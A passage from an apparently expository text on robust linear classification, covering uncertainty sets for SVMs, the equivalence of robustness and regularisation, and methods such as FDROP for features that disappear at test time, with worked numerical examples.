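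The resulting formulas look much like regularisation, the common practice of adding a penalty on the size of w, such as the SVM's λ‖w‖², to the training loss. The penalty is usually meant to prevent overfitting, in which a classifier matches accidents of the training sample and then does worse on new data. Xu and colleagues proved that allowing for errors in the data is equivalent to regularisation for one kind of uncertainty set. They argue that this explains why SVMs do well on new data, but the proof only partly supports that explanation.

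### The worst margin

Let x be the recorded input and x + δ the true one. The adversary chooses the error δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, where the norm can be any measure of length. The true margin is

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ),

and only the last term depends on δ. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value that w·u can take when u has length at most 1. An error and its opposite have the same length, so the adversary can bring the last term down to -ρ‖w‖* whichever label the example has. Therefore

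worst margin = y(w·x + b) - ρ‖w‖*.

The dual norm depends on how the designer measures the error. For the monitor with w = (2, 1) and b = -4, a faulty machine with recorded readings (3, 1) has a margin of 3. The table shows how an error of size ρ = 0.5 can affect this margin.

| What ρ limits | Dual norm of w | Worst true readings | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest error in any one reading (a box) | Sum of absolute weights, 3 | (2.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
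| The Euclidean length of the error (a sphere) | Euclidean length, 2.24 | (2.55, 0.78) | 1.88 |
| The sum of the errors over all readings | Largest absolute weight, 2 | (2.5, 1) | 2 |

In the last row the adversary puts the whole error into the temperature, because temperature has the larger weight.

The hinge loss never falls when the margin falls, so its worst value is max(0, 1 - y(w·x + b) + ρ‖w‖*).

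### Spheres and the maximum-margin SVM

Suppose that some linear classifier separates the training data, and that each true input may lie anywhere within Euclidean distance ρ of the recorded one. The classifier stays on the right side for all possible inputs if

y(w·x + b) ≥ ρ‖w‖

for every example. To find the largest ρ that the data allow, note that doubling w and b doubles both sides. The designer can therefore fix the smallest margin at 1, and the condition becomes ρ ≤ 1/‖w‖. The largest ρ belongs to the shortest w:

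minimise ‖w‖ subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example.

This is the SVM for separable data, also called the maximum-margin classifier. El Ghaoui presents it as a way to handle noise in the data points. It finds the largest spheres, one around each point, that a flat boundary can still separate.

With one healthy machine at (0, 0) and one faulty machine at (3, 4), the points are 5 apart, so the largest radius is 2.5. The solution is w = (0.24, 0.32) and b = -1, and the boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the line between the two points.

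### Boxes and intervals

If each reading can be off by up to ρ independently of the others, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and the designer minimises that sum under the same constraints. For the two machines, the solution is w = (0, 0.5) and b = -1, with ρ = 2. The uncertainty sets are now squares of side 4 that meet where the second reading equals 2. Unlike the classifier for spheres, which uses both readings, this one gives the first reading zero weight. A penalty on absolute weights often sets some of them to exactly zero.

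An absolute value is not linear, but a standard technique removes it. The designer adds a variable t for each weight w, requires -t ≤ w ≤ t, and minimises the sum of the t's. The problem is then a linear program.

Instruments are rarely equally accurate for every feature or every example. In a 2003 technical report, *Robust Classification with Interval Data*, El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis considered data recorded as intervals. They also worked with others on microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once.

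If a feature with weight w is recorded to within ±r for some example, the adversary can use it to reduce that example's margin by up to r|w|. The worst-case margin is the recorded margin minus the sum of these reductions over all features. Suppose the faulty machine's temperature is accurate to within 0.2 and its vibration reading to within 1. The margin can then fall by 0.2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1.4, from 3 to 1.6. Most of that loss comes from vibration, even though temperature has twice the weight. Minimising the worst-case hinge loss therefore favours shifting weight towards the more accurate instrument. Minimising the sum of these hinge losses over the examples is again a linear program, and it works even when no linear classifier can separate the data.

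Intervals are easy to state but can be very pessimistic when there are many features. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1. If each feature can be off by up to 1, the adversary can lower the margin by 100. If the errors are instead independent and random with a standard deviation of 1, they mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the score is only about 3.2 (0.1 × √1000).

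### Ellipsoids and rescaled features

An ellipsoid can take account of both unequal accuracy and errors that tend to occur together. Write the error as δ = ρPu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, where the matrix P fixes the shape. The same steps as for the sphere give

worst margin = y(w·x + b) - ρ‖Pᵀw‖.

When all examples share one P and the data are separable, we can find the largest tolerable ρ by minimising ‖Pᵀw‖ subject to every margin being at least 1. El Ghaoui notes that this is a quadratic program.

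If P is invertible, this is an ordinary SVM on transformed data. Replacing each input x by z = P⁻¹x and setting v = Pᵀw gives v·z = w·x, so the margins do not change, and the quantity to minimise is ‖v‖. If a thermometer has errors of about 2 and a vibration sensor has errors of about 0.1, the transformation divides the temperatures by 2 and the vibration readings by 0.1.

Practitioners make a similar choice when they rescale features to equal variance before training an SVM. Xu and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming ellipsoidal errors on the original scale. The assumption is reasonable if features that vary more also have larger errors, but a feature that varies widely may well be measured precisely.

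If each example has its own matrix P, no single transformation works for all of them. The problem then becomes a second-order cone program with one cone constraint per example.

### Chance constraints and missing values

A hard limit on the error is often artificial. Many instruments have errors with a known standard deviation and no definite maximum. A chance constraint requires the classifier to succeed with a stated probability. Let the true input have mean m and covariance Σ, let ξ ≥ 0 be the loss allowed for this example, and require

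Pr(y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 - ξ) ≥ 1 - ε.

As in the minimax probability machine, the requirement holds if the average margin exceeds 1 - ξ by κ times the score's standard deviation σ(w):

y(w·m + b) - κσ(w) ≥ 1 - ξ.

κ is again Φ⁻¹(1 - ε) for Gaussian errors and √((1 - ε)/ε) if the designer knows only the mean and covariance. At ε = 5%, these are 1.64 and 4.36.

This constraint is identical to the one for an ellipsoid of radius κ. The ellipsoid need not contain 95% of the possible inputs for the constraint to hold with probability 95%, because only errors in one direction can violate it. For a Gaussian in two dimensions, the required radius is 1.64, and an ellipse of that radius contains only about 74% of the probability.

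In *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola (2004) replace each training example with a Gaussian distribution and obtain a cone program of this kind. In *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006) drop the Gaussian assumption, requiring only that means and covariances exist, and derive similar programs for regression. *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information* uses chance constraints for data recorded as intervals.

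A missing value is an extreme case of an uncertain one. The common remedy is imputation, which fills the gap with an estimate and then treats the estimate as a measurement. Suppose the faulty machine has a temperature of 3 and no vibration reading, and that similar machines have vibration readings with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8. Imputation fills in 1, which gives the monitor a margin of 3 and no hinge loss. A chance constraint with ε = 10% and no assumption about the shape of the distribution has κ = 3. With a vibration weight of 1, it subtracts 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the margin falls to 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. Weights of (2.3, 0.1) also give a margin of 3 on the filled-in values, but the constraint then subtracts only 0.24. The cone program thus favours classifiers that depend less on missing values.

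Both papers report that this approach outperformed imputation in experiments, as one would expect if the uncertainty that imputation discards matters. The approach handles values missing from the training data. A feature that is present in training but disappears afterwards requires a different uncertainty set, such as the one in FDROP.

The probability in a chance constraint applies to each example separately. With 1,000 examples and ε = 10%, as many as 100 of them, on average, could exceed their allowed loss.

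### A budget shared across examples

The robust sets so far give every example its own allowance, so the adversary can move all of them to their worst values at once. Xu and colleagues consider this too conservative, because errors in separate measurements seldom all conspire against the classifier. They gave the adversary a single budget c for the whole training set of N examples:

‖δ₁‖ + ... + ‖δ_N‖ ≤ c.

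The adversary may spread the budget thinly or spend it all on one example. If no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every w and b

worst total hinge loss = total hinge loss on the recorded data + c‖w‖*.

Robust training minimises the left side and regularised training minimises the right side, so they have the same solutions. With Euclidean distances, the penalty is c‖w‖. Xu and colleagues note that Bertsimas and Fertis found the result for linear classifiers independently in 2008. El Ghaoui and Lebret connected robustness with regularisation for least squares in 1997, but their result did not carry over directly to classification.

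The first half of the proof shows that the worst loss cannot exceed the right side. Moving one example by δ lowers its margin by at most ‖δ‖ ‖w‖*, and the hinge loss rises by no more than the margin falls. Over all examples, the total loss therefore rises by at most c‖w‖*.

The other half requires only one allowed set of errors that reaches this limit. Suppose the classifier gets an example wrong. Its margin is negative, so its hinge loss is 1 minus the margin and rises by exactly as much as the margin falls. If the adversary uses the whole budget on that example, in the worst direction, the total loss rises by exactly c‖w‖*. Non-separability is needed only here, to ensure that there is a misclassified example whatever w and b the designer picks.

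A one-dimensional example with w = 1, b = 0 and three training points can be checked by hand. In the third column, the adversary uses a shared budget of 0.4 on the last point, moving it from 0.3 to 0.7. In the fourth, it moves every point by 0.4.

| Point and label | Hinge loss as recorded | With a shared budget of 0.4 | With every point moved by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, label +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
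| 0.5, label +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.3, label -1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The shared budget raises the loss by 0.4 × 1, which matches the theorem. Using it all on the middle point, or dividing it between the last two, would raise the loss by the same amount. With a separate allowance for each point, the loss rises by 0.8, or 0.4 for each of the last two points. The first point has a margin of 2, so it still has no loss after moving by 0.4. Protecting each point separately also acts like a penalty on w, but the penalty's strength depends on how many points are near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

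Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 separates these three points. The equality holds at w = 1 and b = 0 because that classifier gets the last point wrong, but it fails for some other classifiers. With w = 20 and b = -8, the margins are 32, 2 and 2, so the hinge loss on the recorded data is zero. A budget of 0.4 can lower one of the smaller margins from 2 to -6, for a loss of 7. The penalty formula gives 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is 1 too high because lowering the margin from 2 to 1 adds no hinge loss.

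On separable data the two problems can therefore have different solutions. With a budget of 0.05, regularised training on the three points selects w = 10 and b = -4, giving an objective of 0.5. Doubling both w and b reduces the worst-case loss to 0, and scaling them up further keeps it there, so all of these larger values solve the robust problem. These classifiers all have a threshold of 0.4 and so make the same predictions, but regularised and robust training are not guaranteed to agree in general.

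### Other budgets and the squared penalty

The worst loss is the same if the adversary may move only one example, by up to c, instead of dividing a total distance of c among several, because the second half of the proof used only single-example errors. Xu and colleagues show that the equality holds for every set of errors that includes all of these and lies within the set of all ways to divide the budget. An SVM is therefore as well protected against one error of size c as against many small errors that add up to c.

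By contrast, if separate allowances are to cover every movement that a shared budget of c permits, each of the N examples must be allowed to move by c. The total movement can then reach Nc, and the penalty can reach Nc‖w‖*. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why Trafalis and Gilbert found in 2007 that regularised classifiers often did better than classifiers with separate allowances when the noise was neutral rather than adversarial.

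The usual SVM uses the penalty λ‖w‖² instead of c‖w‖. Because the loss and the norm are both convex, the two penalties produce the same set of classifiers as λ and c vary. A given λ and c produce the same classifier when the penalties have the same slope at the solution, which means c = 2λ‖w‖. With λ = 0.1 and a solution of length 2, the SVM is protected against a total disturbance of 0.4. If λ is set in advance, the disturbance budget c is known only after training, because it depends on the length of the solution.

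The equivalence also suggests ways to choose the penalty. A designer who can simulate the measurement errors can set c so that the total error stays below it with probability 95%. With that probability, the total hinge loss on the true inputs is at most the objective she minimises, for every w and b. Xu and colleagues contrast this limit on a high quantile of the total loss with earlier chance-constrained classifiers, which controlled a high quantile of the loss on each example separately.

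If she instead has a probability distribution for the total error and wants to minimise the average worst-case loss, she can set c to the distribution's mean, because the penalty is linear in c. If the total error is equally likely to be 2 or 6, for example, she sets c = 4. Both methods avoid cross-validation, the usual practice of trying several penalties and comparing the results on held-out data, but they need a description of the errors that many users do not have. Xu and colleagues also suggest splitting the training data into two equal halves and treating one as a disturbed copy of the other to estimate the size and shape of the variation.

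### Does robustness explain why SVMs generalise?

A classifier generalises if it does about as well on new data as on its training data. The standard explanation for why regularisation helps is that a penalty on w restricts the classifier to a less complex family, which has fewer ways to fit the sample by accident. Xu and colleagues instead explain it by treating the test examples as a disturbed copy of the training examples. A classifier that tolerates the disturbance will then do well on both.

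When the disturbance has a known size, this argument does not require independent examples or a small family of classifiers. Suppose each of 1,000 test machines has a counterpart in the training data with the same label, and their readings differ by 0.05 on average. If w has length 2, the average hinge loss on the test machines is at most 0.1 higher than on the training machines. This bound follows from the first half of the proof, so it also holds for separable data.

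Test examples usually don't come paired with training examples, so Xu and colleagues construct the pairs. They assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Their argument has four steps.

1. Divide the region into small cubes, so that any two points in the same cube are within distance c of each other.
2. Draw N training examples and N test examples. As N grows, the number of examples with each label in each cube becomes nearly the same, as a share of N, in both samples.
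3. Pair each test example with a training example that has the same label and lies in the same cube. A share γ of the test examples remains unpaired, and γ tends to zero as N grows.
4. Each paired example is within c of its partner, so moving from one to the other raises the hinge loss by at most c‖w‖. At worst, the classifier gets all the unpaired examples wrong.

The test error is therefore at most

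γ + c‖w‖ + the average hinge loss on the training data.

Here c is an allowance for each example, rather than a total as before. If c shrinks slowly enough as N grows, the classifier's error tends to the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on that distribution, a property called consistency. Steinwart proved this for SVMs in 2005, and Xu and colleagues follow his proof except in one step, where they replace measures of complexity and stability with the pairing argument.

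The full result covers SVMs with kernels, where the penalty protects against disturbances of the mapped vector φ(x) rather than of x itself. For a smooth kernel, the two kinds of disturbance are closely related. With the Gaussian kernel exp(-‖x - z‖²), moving an input by 0.1 moves the mapped vector by about 0.14. Xu and colleagues contrast this with a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise, so that any change to an input, however small, moves the mapped vector by 1.41. An SVM trained with this kernel can memorise the training data almost perfectly, but it gives the same answer for every input outside that data, and its test error can stay at 50% however much training data is used.

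This example is good evidence for their view. In both cases, the SVM has the same penalty and the same robustness to disturbances of φ(x), but it generalises only when the mapping keeps small changes to the input small.

The consistency proof is weaker evidence, because it concerns the limit of unlimited data. Suppose there are ten features between 0 and 1, and c = 0.5. The cubes must then have sides of about 0.16, so covering the region takes seven along each axis, or 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) in total. The bound that Xu and colleagues give for γ does not rule out that more than 10% of the test examples are unpaired until N exceeds about 300 billion. SVMs work well on data sets of a few hundred examples, so this argument cannot explain their success there. The number of cubes also measures complexity, but of the inputs rather than the family of classifiers.

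Xu and colleagues write that their result establishes robustness as the reason regularised SVMs generalise well. The proof shows that robustness to small changes in the input, together with enough data, is sufficient for consistency. It does not rule out the standard explanation that regularisation works by limiting complexity, because the penalty keeps w short, which limits both complexity and how fast the score can change.

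The equivalence is an identity about training losses, so it also holds for data without measurement error, and the success of a penalty on some data set is not evidence that such errors were present. For the Gaussian kernel, distinct training points are always separable after the mapping, so the penalised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The disturbances affect only the inputs, so the theorem does not protect against wrong labels.

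A shared budget also does not protect each new input by a fixed amount. With 10,000 training examples and c = 10, an adversary who spreads the budget evenly can move each example by only 0.001. A designer who needs the classifier to withstand an error of 0.5 in any future reading must require margins of at least 0.5‖w‖* on the inputs that matter. Wasserstein sets, which limit how far probability may move on average, do not guarantee a fixed amount of protection for each input either.

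### Data that cannot be negative

Xu and colleagues' theorem requires a symmetric uncertainty set, in which the worst error in one direction is as bad as the worst in the opposite direction. This does not suit many quantities, such as concentrations, prices and power demands, which are always positive and often have errors proportional to their size. If a recorded concentration of 2 may be off by 3, a symmetric interval runs from -1 to 5, so the adversary can choose an impossible negative concentration.

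Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, proposed an asymmetric set for such data. For a single feature, let z be the ratio of the true value to the recorded one. The set contains every ratio for which

z - ln z - 1 ≤ τ,

where τ ≥ 0 sets the size. The left side is zero at z = 1 and grows without limit as z approaches either zero or infinity, so the true value stays positive however large τ is. At τ = 0.5 the ratio can lie between 0.30 and 2.36. A recorded concentration of 2 then stands for anything between 0.60 and 4.72. A symmetric interval with the same upper end would extend down to -0.72. For several features, Tanaka and colleagues calculate the left side for each one and limit a norm of the resulting vector, after multiplying it by a matrix that can reflect correlations.

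The dual-norm formula no longer applies because the loss of margin now depends on the label, so no single penalty on w can represent it for both labels. Suppose the feature has a recorded value of 1 and a weight of 1. For an example with label +1, the adversary lowers the value to 0.30, which reduces the margin by 0.70. For label -1, it raises the value to 2.36, which reduces the margin by 1.36.

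The problem nevertheless stays convex. In one dimension, if the feature has recorded value x and weight w, the least it can contribute to the margin is the maximum over u > 0 of

u ln(1 + ywx/u) - τu,

where u must be large enough to keep the logarithm's argument positive. In the example with label +1, the best u is about 0.43 and the maximum is 0.30, as it should be. The designer can make u another variable in the training problem and let the solver choose it together with w and b. The logarithms take the problem outside the linear and second-order cone programs used for boxes and ellipsoids. Tanaka and colleagues solved it with a general-purpose optimiser, and they name faster algorithms as a subject for future work.

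They also show how large τ must be to cover the true values with a given probability, if the features are independent and their logarithms are Gaussian. This rule gives a wider range than necessary. For one feature whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2, a 95% guarantee gives ratios from 0.50 to 1.74, although the interval from 0.68 to 1.48 already contains 95% of the values.

Tanaka and colleagues tested the set on classification using 100 examples from a public wine-quality data set, half for training and half for testing. They removed the SVM's penalty on w and gave each training point its own asymmetric set. As they increased τ, the objective and test accuracy changed much as they do in an ordinary SVM when the penalty is increased. This suggests that the resemblance to regularisation extends beyond the theorem's symmetric sets and shared budgets, but with only 50 test examples,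 one prediction changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

Their other experiment, on planning the use of solar panels and a battery, measured the benefit of protection directly. They planned from the average sunlight in March 2022 and tested the plans on the days of March 2023. They recorded each day's worst hourly shortfall in solar power as a percentage of the supply expected in that hour. This shortfall averaged about 42.3% for the ordinary plan and under 40.5% for the robust plans. The robust plans also cost at least 1.1% less to run, including the power bought to cover the shortfalls.

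## What if features disappear after training?

A classifier may lose an informative feature after training, even if its training data was complete and accurate. A few pixels may fail in the camera that a face recogniser uses, spammers may drop the words that a filter relies on to detect them, or a patient's insurance may not cover a blood test that a diagnostic program uses. A designer who allows only for small measurement errors has not prepared for these losses.

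In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the adversary delete K features from every example, chosen separately for each one. They called the resulting classifier FDROP. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis gave a longer account in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), adding a faster algorithm and a larger experiment.

Deleting a feature means setting it to zero. That is the right model for a word that no longer occurs or a pixel that has gone black. It is less suitable for a temperature, because zero is a possible reading, and switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would change what deletion does to the score. If the designer first subtracts each feature's average, deletion replaces the missing value with the average, which is often a sensible guess.

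### The K largest contributions

The margin y(w·x + b) is a sum with one term ywⱼxⱼ for each feature j, plus yb for the offset. Call ywⱼxⱼ the contribution of feature j. Deleting a feature removes its contribution and leaves the others alone, so the adversary maximises the hinge loss by deleting the K features with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of those K contributions, then

worst margin = y(w·x + b) - s.

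The adversary may not delete the offset. FDROP minimises

½‖w‖² + C × the sum of the worst-case hinge losses,

where C > 0 sets the weight of the losses, so a large C has the same effect as a small λ in the earlier formula. With K = 0 this is the ordinary SVM.

Suppose an example has x = (1, 1, 1) and y = +1, with b = 0 and K = 1. Before any deletion, the weights (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both give a margin of 1.5 and no hinge loss. With the first set of weights, the adversary deletes the first feature, which leaves a margin of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4. With the second, deleting any one feature leaves a margin of 1 and still no loss.

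The SVM's penalty is also smaller for the second set of weights, whose squared length is 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the first. But when one feature has larger values than the others, the penalty is smaller if the classifier relies more on that feature. For x = (3, 1, 1), the shortest w with a margin of 1 is about (0.27, 0.09, 0.09). The first feature then contributes 0.82 of the margin, and deleting it leaves a loss of 0.82. The shortest w that has no loss after any single deletion is (1/6, 1/2, 1/2), which makes all three contributions equal to 0.5. This w is about 2.4 times as long, so its penalty is larger.

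### From a search to a quadratic program

Finding the worst deletion for a given w only requires sorting the contributions. Training is harder because the order changes as w changes. The designer could write a separate constraint for every possible deletion, but deleting 10 of 57 features would require about 43 billion constraints for each training example. Globerson and Roweis use two steps to avoid listing every deletion.

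First they let the adversary delete fractions of features. Write gⱼ for the contribution of feature j and aⱼ for the share of it that the adversary deletes. The adversary's problem becomes

maximise a₁g₁ + ... + a_d g_d, with every aⱼ between 0 and 1 and the shares adding up to K.

Deleting fractions of features does not help the adversary. The objective is linear, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, where each share is either 0 or 1. For example, with contributions of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 and K = 1, deleting half of each of the first two features removes 0.6, while deleting all of the first removes 0.9.

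The second step uses linear-programming duality, which pairs every linear maximisation with a minimisation that has the same optimal value. For the adversary's problem the partner is

minimise Kz + v₁ + ... + v_d, with z + vⱼ ≥ gⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

One can read z as a fixed amount counted for each deletion and vⱼ as the amount by which feature j's contribution exceeds z. Any z and v that satisfy the constraints give an upper limit on the damage, since K deletions can remove at most Kz plus the sum of the vⱼ. Setting z to the Kth largest contribution makes the limit exact. In the example, z = 0.9 with no excess gives 0.9, and so does z = 0.3 with v₁ = 0.6. Choosing z = 0.2 gives 1.1, which is looser but still valid.

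The exchange matters because the designer is minimising too. As long as the adversary's problem was a maximisation, it multiplied the unknown shares by the unknown weights. Now the solver can choose z and v together with w and b, and it has every reason to bring the limit down to the true damage. The full problem is

minimise ½‖w‖² + C × the sum of ξ over the examples,

where each example has its own ξ, z and v, and must satisfy

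ξ ≥ 1 - y(w·x + b) + Kz + v₁ + ... + v_d, with ξ ≥ 0,

z + vⱼ ≥ ywⱼxⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0 for every feature j.

This is a convex quadratic program, so a solver can find its global optimum in polynomial time. With n examples and d features, the program has on the order of nd variables. For 100 images of 784 pixels each, it has 79,385 variables, compared with 885 for an SVM.

In an ordinary SVM, w is a weighted sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The dual of the whole training problem shows that w has the same form in FDROP, except that the adversary can delete fractions of each example's features. For x = (1, 1, 1), it deletes one third of each feature. For x = (3, 1, 1), it deletes 89% of the first feature and 5% of each of the others. One can think of these fractions as the probabilities with which a clever opponent would pick each feature to delete if the designer could exploit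 a predictable choice.

### Data sets with many features

General-purpose solvers for quadratic programs need memory that grows with the square of nd and time per iteration that grows with its cube. Training a spam filter on 4,000 emails with a vocabulary of about 207,000 words would involve over 800 million variables. For such problems, Globerson and colleagues use a bundle method to solve the original form, in which w is the only unknown.

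The total worst-case loss is a convex function of w made of flat pieces, so a plane that touches it at any point lies below it everywhere. The algorithm builds up a collection of such planes.

1. At the current w, find the K largest contributions for each example and delete those features.
2. Add up the remaining losses and their slopes. Each example with a positive loss adds -yx to the slope, with the deleted features of x set to zero. The total defines a new plane.
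3. Minimise ½‖w‖² plus C times the highest plane, or plus zero where all the planes are negative. This is a small quadratic program with one constraint per plane, and its solution is the next w.
4. The minimum in step 3 can't exceed the true optimum, and the actual objective at any w can't be below it. Stop when the two are close enough.

Each round takes time and memory proportional to nd. In theory, the number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the required accuracy. In practice, Globerson and colleagues needed at most a few hundred.

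### When the same features vanish from every example

FDROP's adversary can delete different pixels from different images, but a dead pixel in a broken camera is dead in every picture. The natural model for hardware failure is therefore uniform deletion, in which the adversary picks K features once and deletes them from all the examples.

The difference can be large. Suppose a filter can recognise 50 spam emails only by one word and another 50 only by a second word. With K = 1, the FDROP adversary disguises all 100, while the uniform adversary disguises 50. FDROP's adversary can also make any uniform deletion, so FDROP protects against uniform deletions too, but it is more pessimistic.

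The more realistic problem is harder to solve. It is still convex in w, but the adversary's best move for a given w is hard to find. The adversary must now maximise a sum of hinge losses, and sorting features by total contribution doesn't work because the hinge loss is zero whenever the margin is at least 1. A feature that contributes 5 to a single example with a margin of 10 has a larger total than one that contributes 1 to each of three examples with margins of 1, but deleting the first causes no loss, whereas deleting the second causes a loss of 3. Globerson and Roweis know of no efficient method, which leaves trying every set of K features, and that is practical only when there are few sets. In their experiments K often had to be at least 10.

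Feature selection, the search for a small set of features that is enough for good predictions, is harder to optimize than guarding against the loss of the best features. Choosing the best K features means minimizing over sets of features as well as over w, and the minimum of several convex functions is generally not convex. Guarding against their loss involves a maximum of convex functions instead, which is convex. Globerson and Roweis therefore suggest using FDROP to select features by looking at which ones the adversary tends to delete, and report that in a first evaluation this did about as well as a standard method based on information gain.

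Kernels add another difficulty, because the inner products in FDROP's dual are between partly deleted examples, and the shares deleted are also unknown. With a Gaussian kernel, deleting a feature multiplies the kernel value by a factor that differs for each training example. The harm from deleting it therefore depends on which other features are already gone, so the features have no separate contributions to sort. Globerson and colleagues expect the training problem for a non-linear kernel to be non-convex in most cases, and leave finding a globally optimal algorithm as an open challenge.

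### Digits with missing pixels

In a first, artificial test, Globerson and Roweis made one of 20 features much more informative than the rest and deleted it from the test examples with increasing probability. The SVM's error rose with that probability, while FDROP's error with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.

They then used MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They chose 12 pairs of digits that an SVM confused more than 5% of the time, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5, and trained on only 50 examples of each digit. They left the training images intact but deleted between 0 and 150 pixels at random from each test image. They repeated the experiment on 20 random subsets of the data.

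FDROP's error grew more slowly than the SVM's as more pixels disappeared. The best value of K also grew with the number of deleted pixels but stayed below it. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 random deletions, the best K was 25. Training against well-chosen deletions can therefore prepare a classifier for a larger number of random ones. With K = 50, the adversary removed the pixels that distinguish a 5 from a 3, leaving an image that looked much like a 3.

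These results come from conditions that suit FDROP. An SVM is likely to overfit with 50 examples per digit, and the easy pairs of digits were excluded. The researchers also tuned K separately for each level of deletion, using 200 held-out images with the same number of pixels deleted as the test images. A designer who doesn't know how many features will fail can't do that. They tuned the SVM's C in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but both error rates are probably lower than they would be in practice.

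### Spam from other inboxes

For email, Globerson and Roweis first used two small collections, with vocabularies of 57 and 185 terms, and again trained on 50 examples. On the 57-term collection, FDROP beat the SVM even with no words deleted. On the 185-term collection, FDROP was better for up to 20 deleted words. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always predicting the more common class.

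The larger test, in the 2008 chapter, used data from a 2006 competition at ECML, a European machine-learning conference, with no features artificially deleted. The training set contained 4,000 emails from one inbox, and the test set contained 7,500 emails from three others, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. Globerson and colleagues recorded only whether each word occurred and scaled every email to length 1. They chose C and K on a separate tuning set.

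| Method | K | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0 | 77.20% | 90.02% |
| FDROP | 14 | 86.63% | 94.03% |

The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen spam email receives a higher spam score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. FDROP misclassified about 1,000 emails and the SVM about 1,710.

This is the best evidence for FDROP, because the change between training and test was real. A gap of 700 mistakes is much too large to be due to chance in which emails were sampled. But there were only three test inboxes, and users differ more than single emails do. The experiment also compared FDROP only with the SVM, so it doesn't show whether FDROP did better because words were missing from the new inboxes or because spreading weight over more words is better regularisation for text in general.

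The adversary also doesn't match a spammer very closely. Spammers misspell words and add innocent ones as well as leaving words out, as Globerson and colleagues acknowledge. FDROP also deletes words from legitimate emails to make them resemble spam, which nobody has a motive to do. The derivation doesn't require the same K for every example, so a designer could set K to zero for legitimate mail and stop guarding against those deletions.

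### How large should K be?

If the features do not change, or if the training set is so large that overfitting is not a concern, planning for deletion can make a classifier worse. Globerson and colleagues therefore recommend choosing K by its error on held-out data, with K = 0 among the candidates. The method then reduces to the SVM when planning for deletion does not lower that error.

Tuning changes the meaning of K, however. In the minimax problem, K is an assumption about what the adversary can do. Once the designer picks K for accuracy on held-out data, it is a setting like C, and K = 14 does not mean that 14 words will go missing from each email. The held-out data must also resemble the data the classifier will be used on. If the designer holds back part of an intact training set, no features are missing from it, so a low error at K = 0 does not show how well the classifier will work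 when a sensor fails. She would have to delete features from the held-out examples herself, as Globerson and Roweis did with the digits, and decide how many to delete.

### Features of unequal importance

*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) gives every feature a value and lets the adversary delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. The value can represent how informative a feature is, or what a medical test costs. A limit on the number of deleted features would treat a pixel in the corner of an image the same as one in the centre.

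Dekel and Shamir also replace the penalty with a cap on every weight, so that no |wⱼ| may exceed C. An SVM that penalises ‖w‖² may still put most of its weight on the one or two best features, and penalising the sum of absolute weights encourages this even more. That second penalty was right for independent errors in every reading, but it is a poor choice when whole features can vanish. Under the cap, a classifier can only reach a large margin by using many features.

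The required margin grows as more features survive. With 100 features of value 1 and N = 20, an example needs a margin of 1 when 80 features remain and 1.25 when all 100 do. Each set of features that the adversary may leave adds a constraint, so there are again far too many constraints. As in FDROP, the solution is to allow fractional deletions and take the dual. The result is a linear program because a ceiling now replaces the penalty. The program is exact if every feature has value 0 or 1 and N is a whole number. With other values, the adversary in the relaxed problem may delete a fraction of one feature, and the optimal loss can be too high by up to a known amount.

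The paper's simplest experiment shows the danger of concentrating weight on a few features. It used 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped 20% of the labels, and added two features that were exact copies of the label. With one copy deleted from the test data, both the SVM and the paper's linear program made no errors. With both deleted, the SVM's error rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, while the linear program's was 22%, only just above the best possible. The linear program was prepared for exactly this loss because it had been given a value of 10 for each copy and an N of 20, settings that an SVM doesn't have.

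Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, tested the approach against FDROP on larger data. They simulated an adversary that deletes the most useful features of each test example within a fixed budget. The two methods did about equally well on breast cancer and spam data, and both beat the SVM. On two sets of handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels carry similar information, the new methods were clearly better than FDROP. The feature values may explain some of that advantage, because they constrained the simulated adversary, while FDROP counts all features equally and so was trained for a different adversary.

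When Dekel and colleagues gave all MNIST pixels the same value, the adversary could ruin every classifier they tried, including FDROP, even with a small budget. The task became feasible when they raised the value of the important pixels, so that removing each one used more of the adversary's budget. They justify this by suggesting that an engineer could use more reliable sensors for those pixels. If she can't, she will get less protection than the results with weighted budgets indicate.

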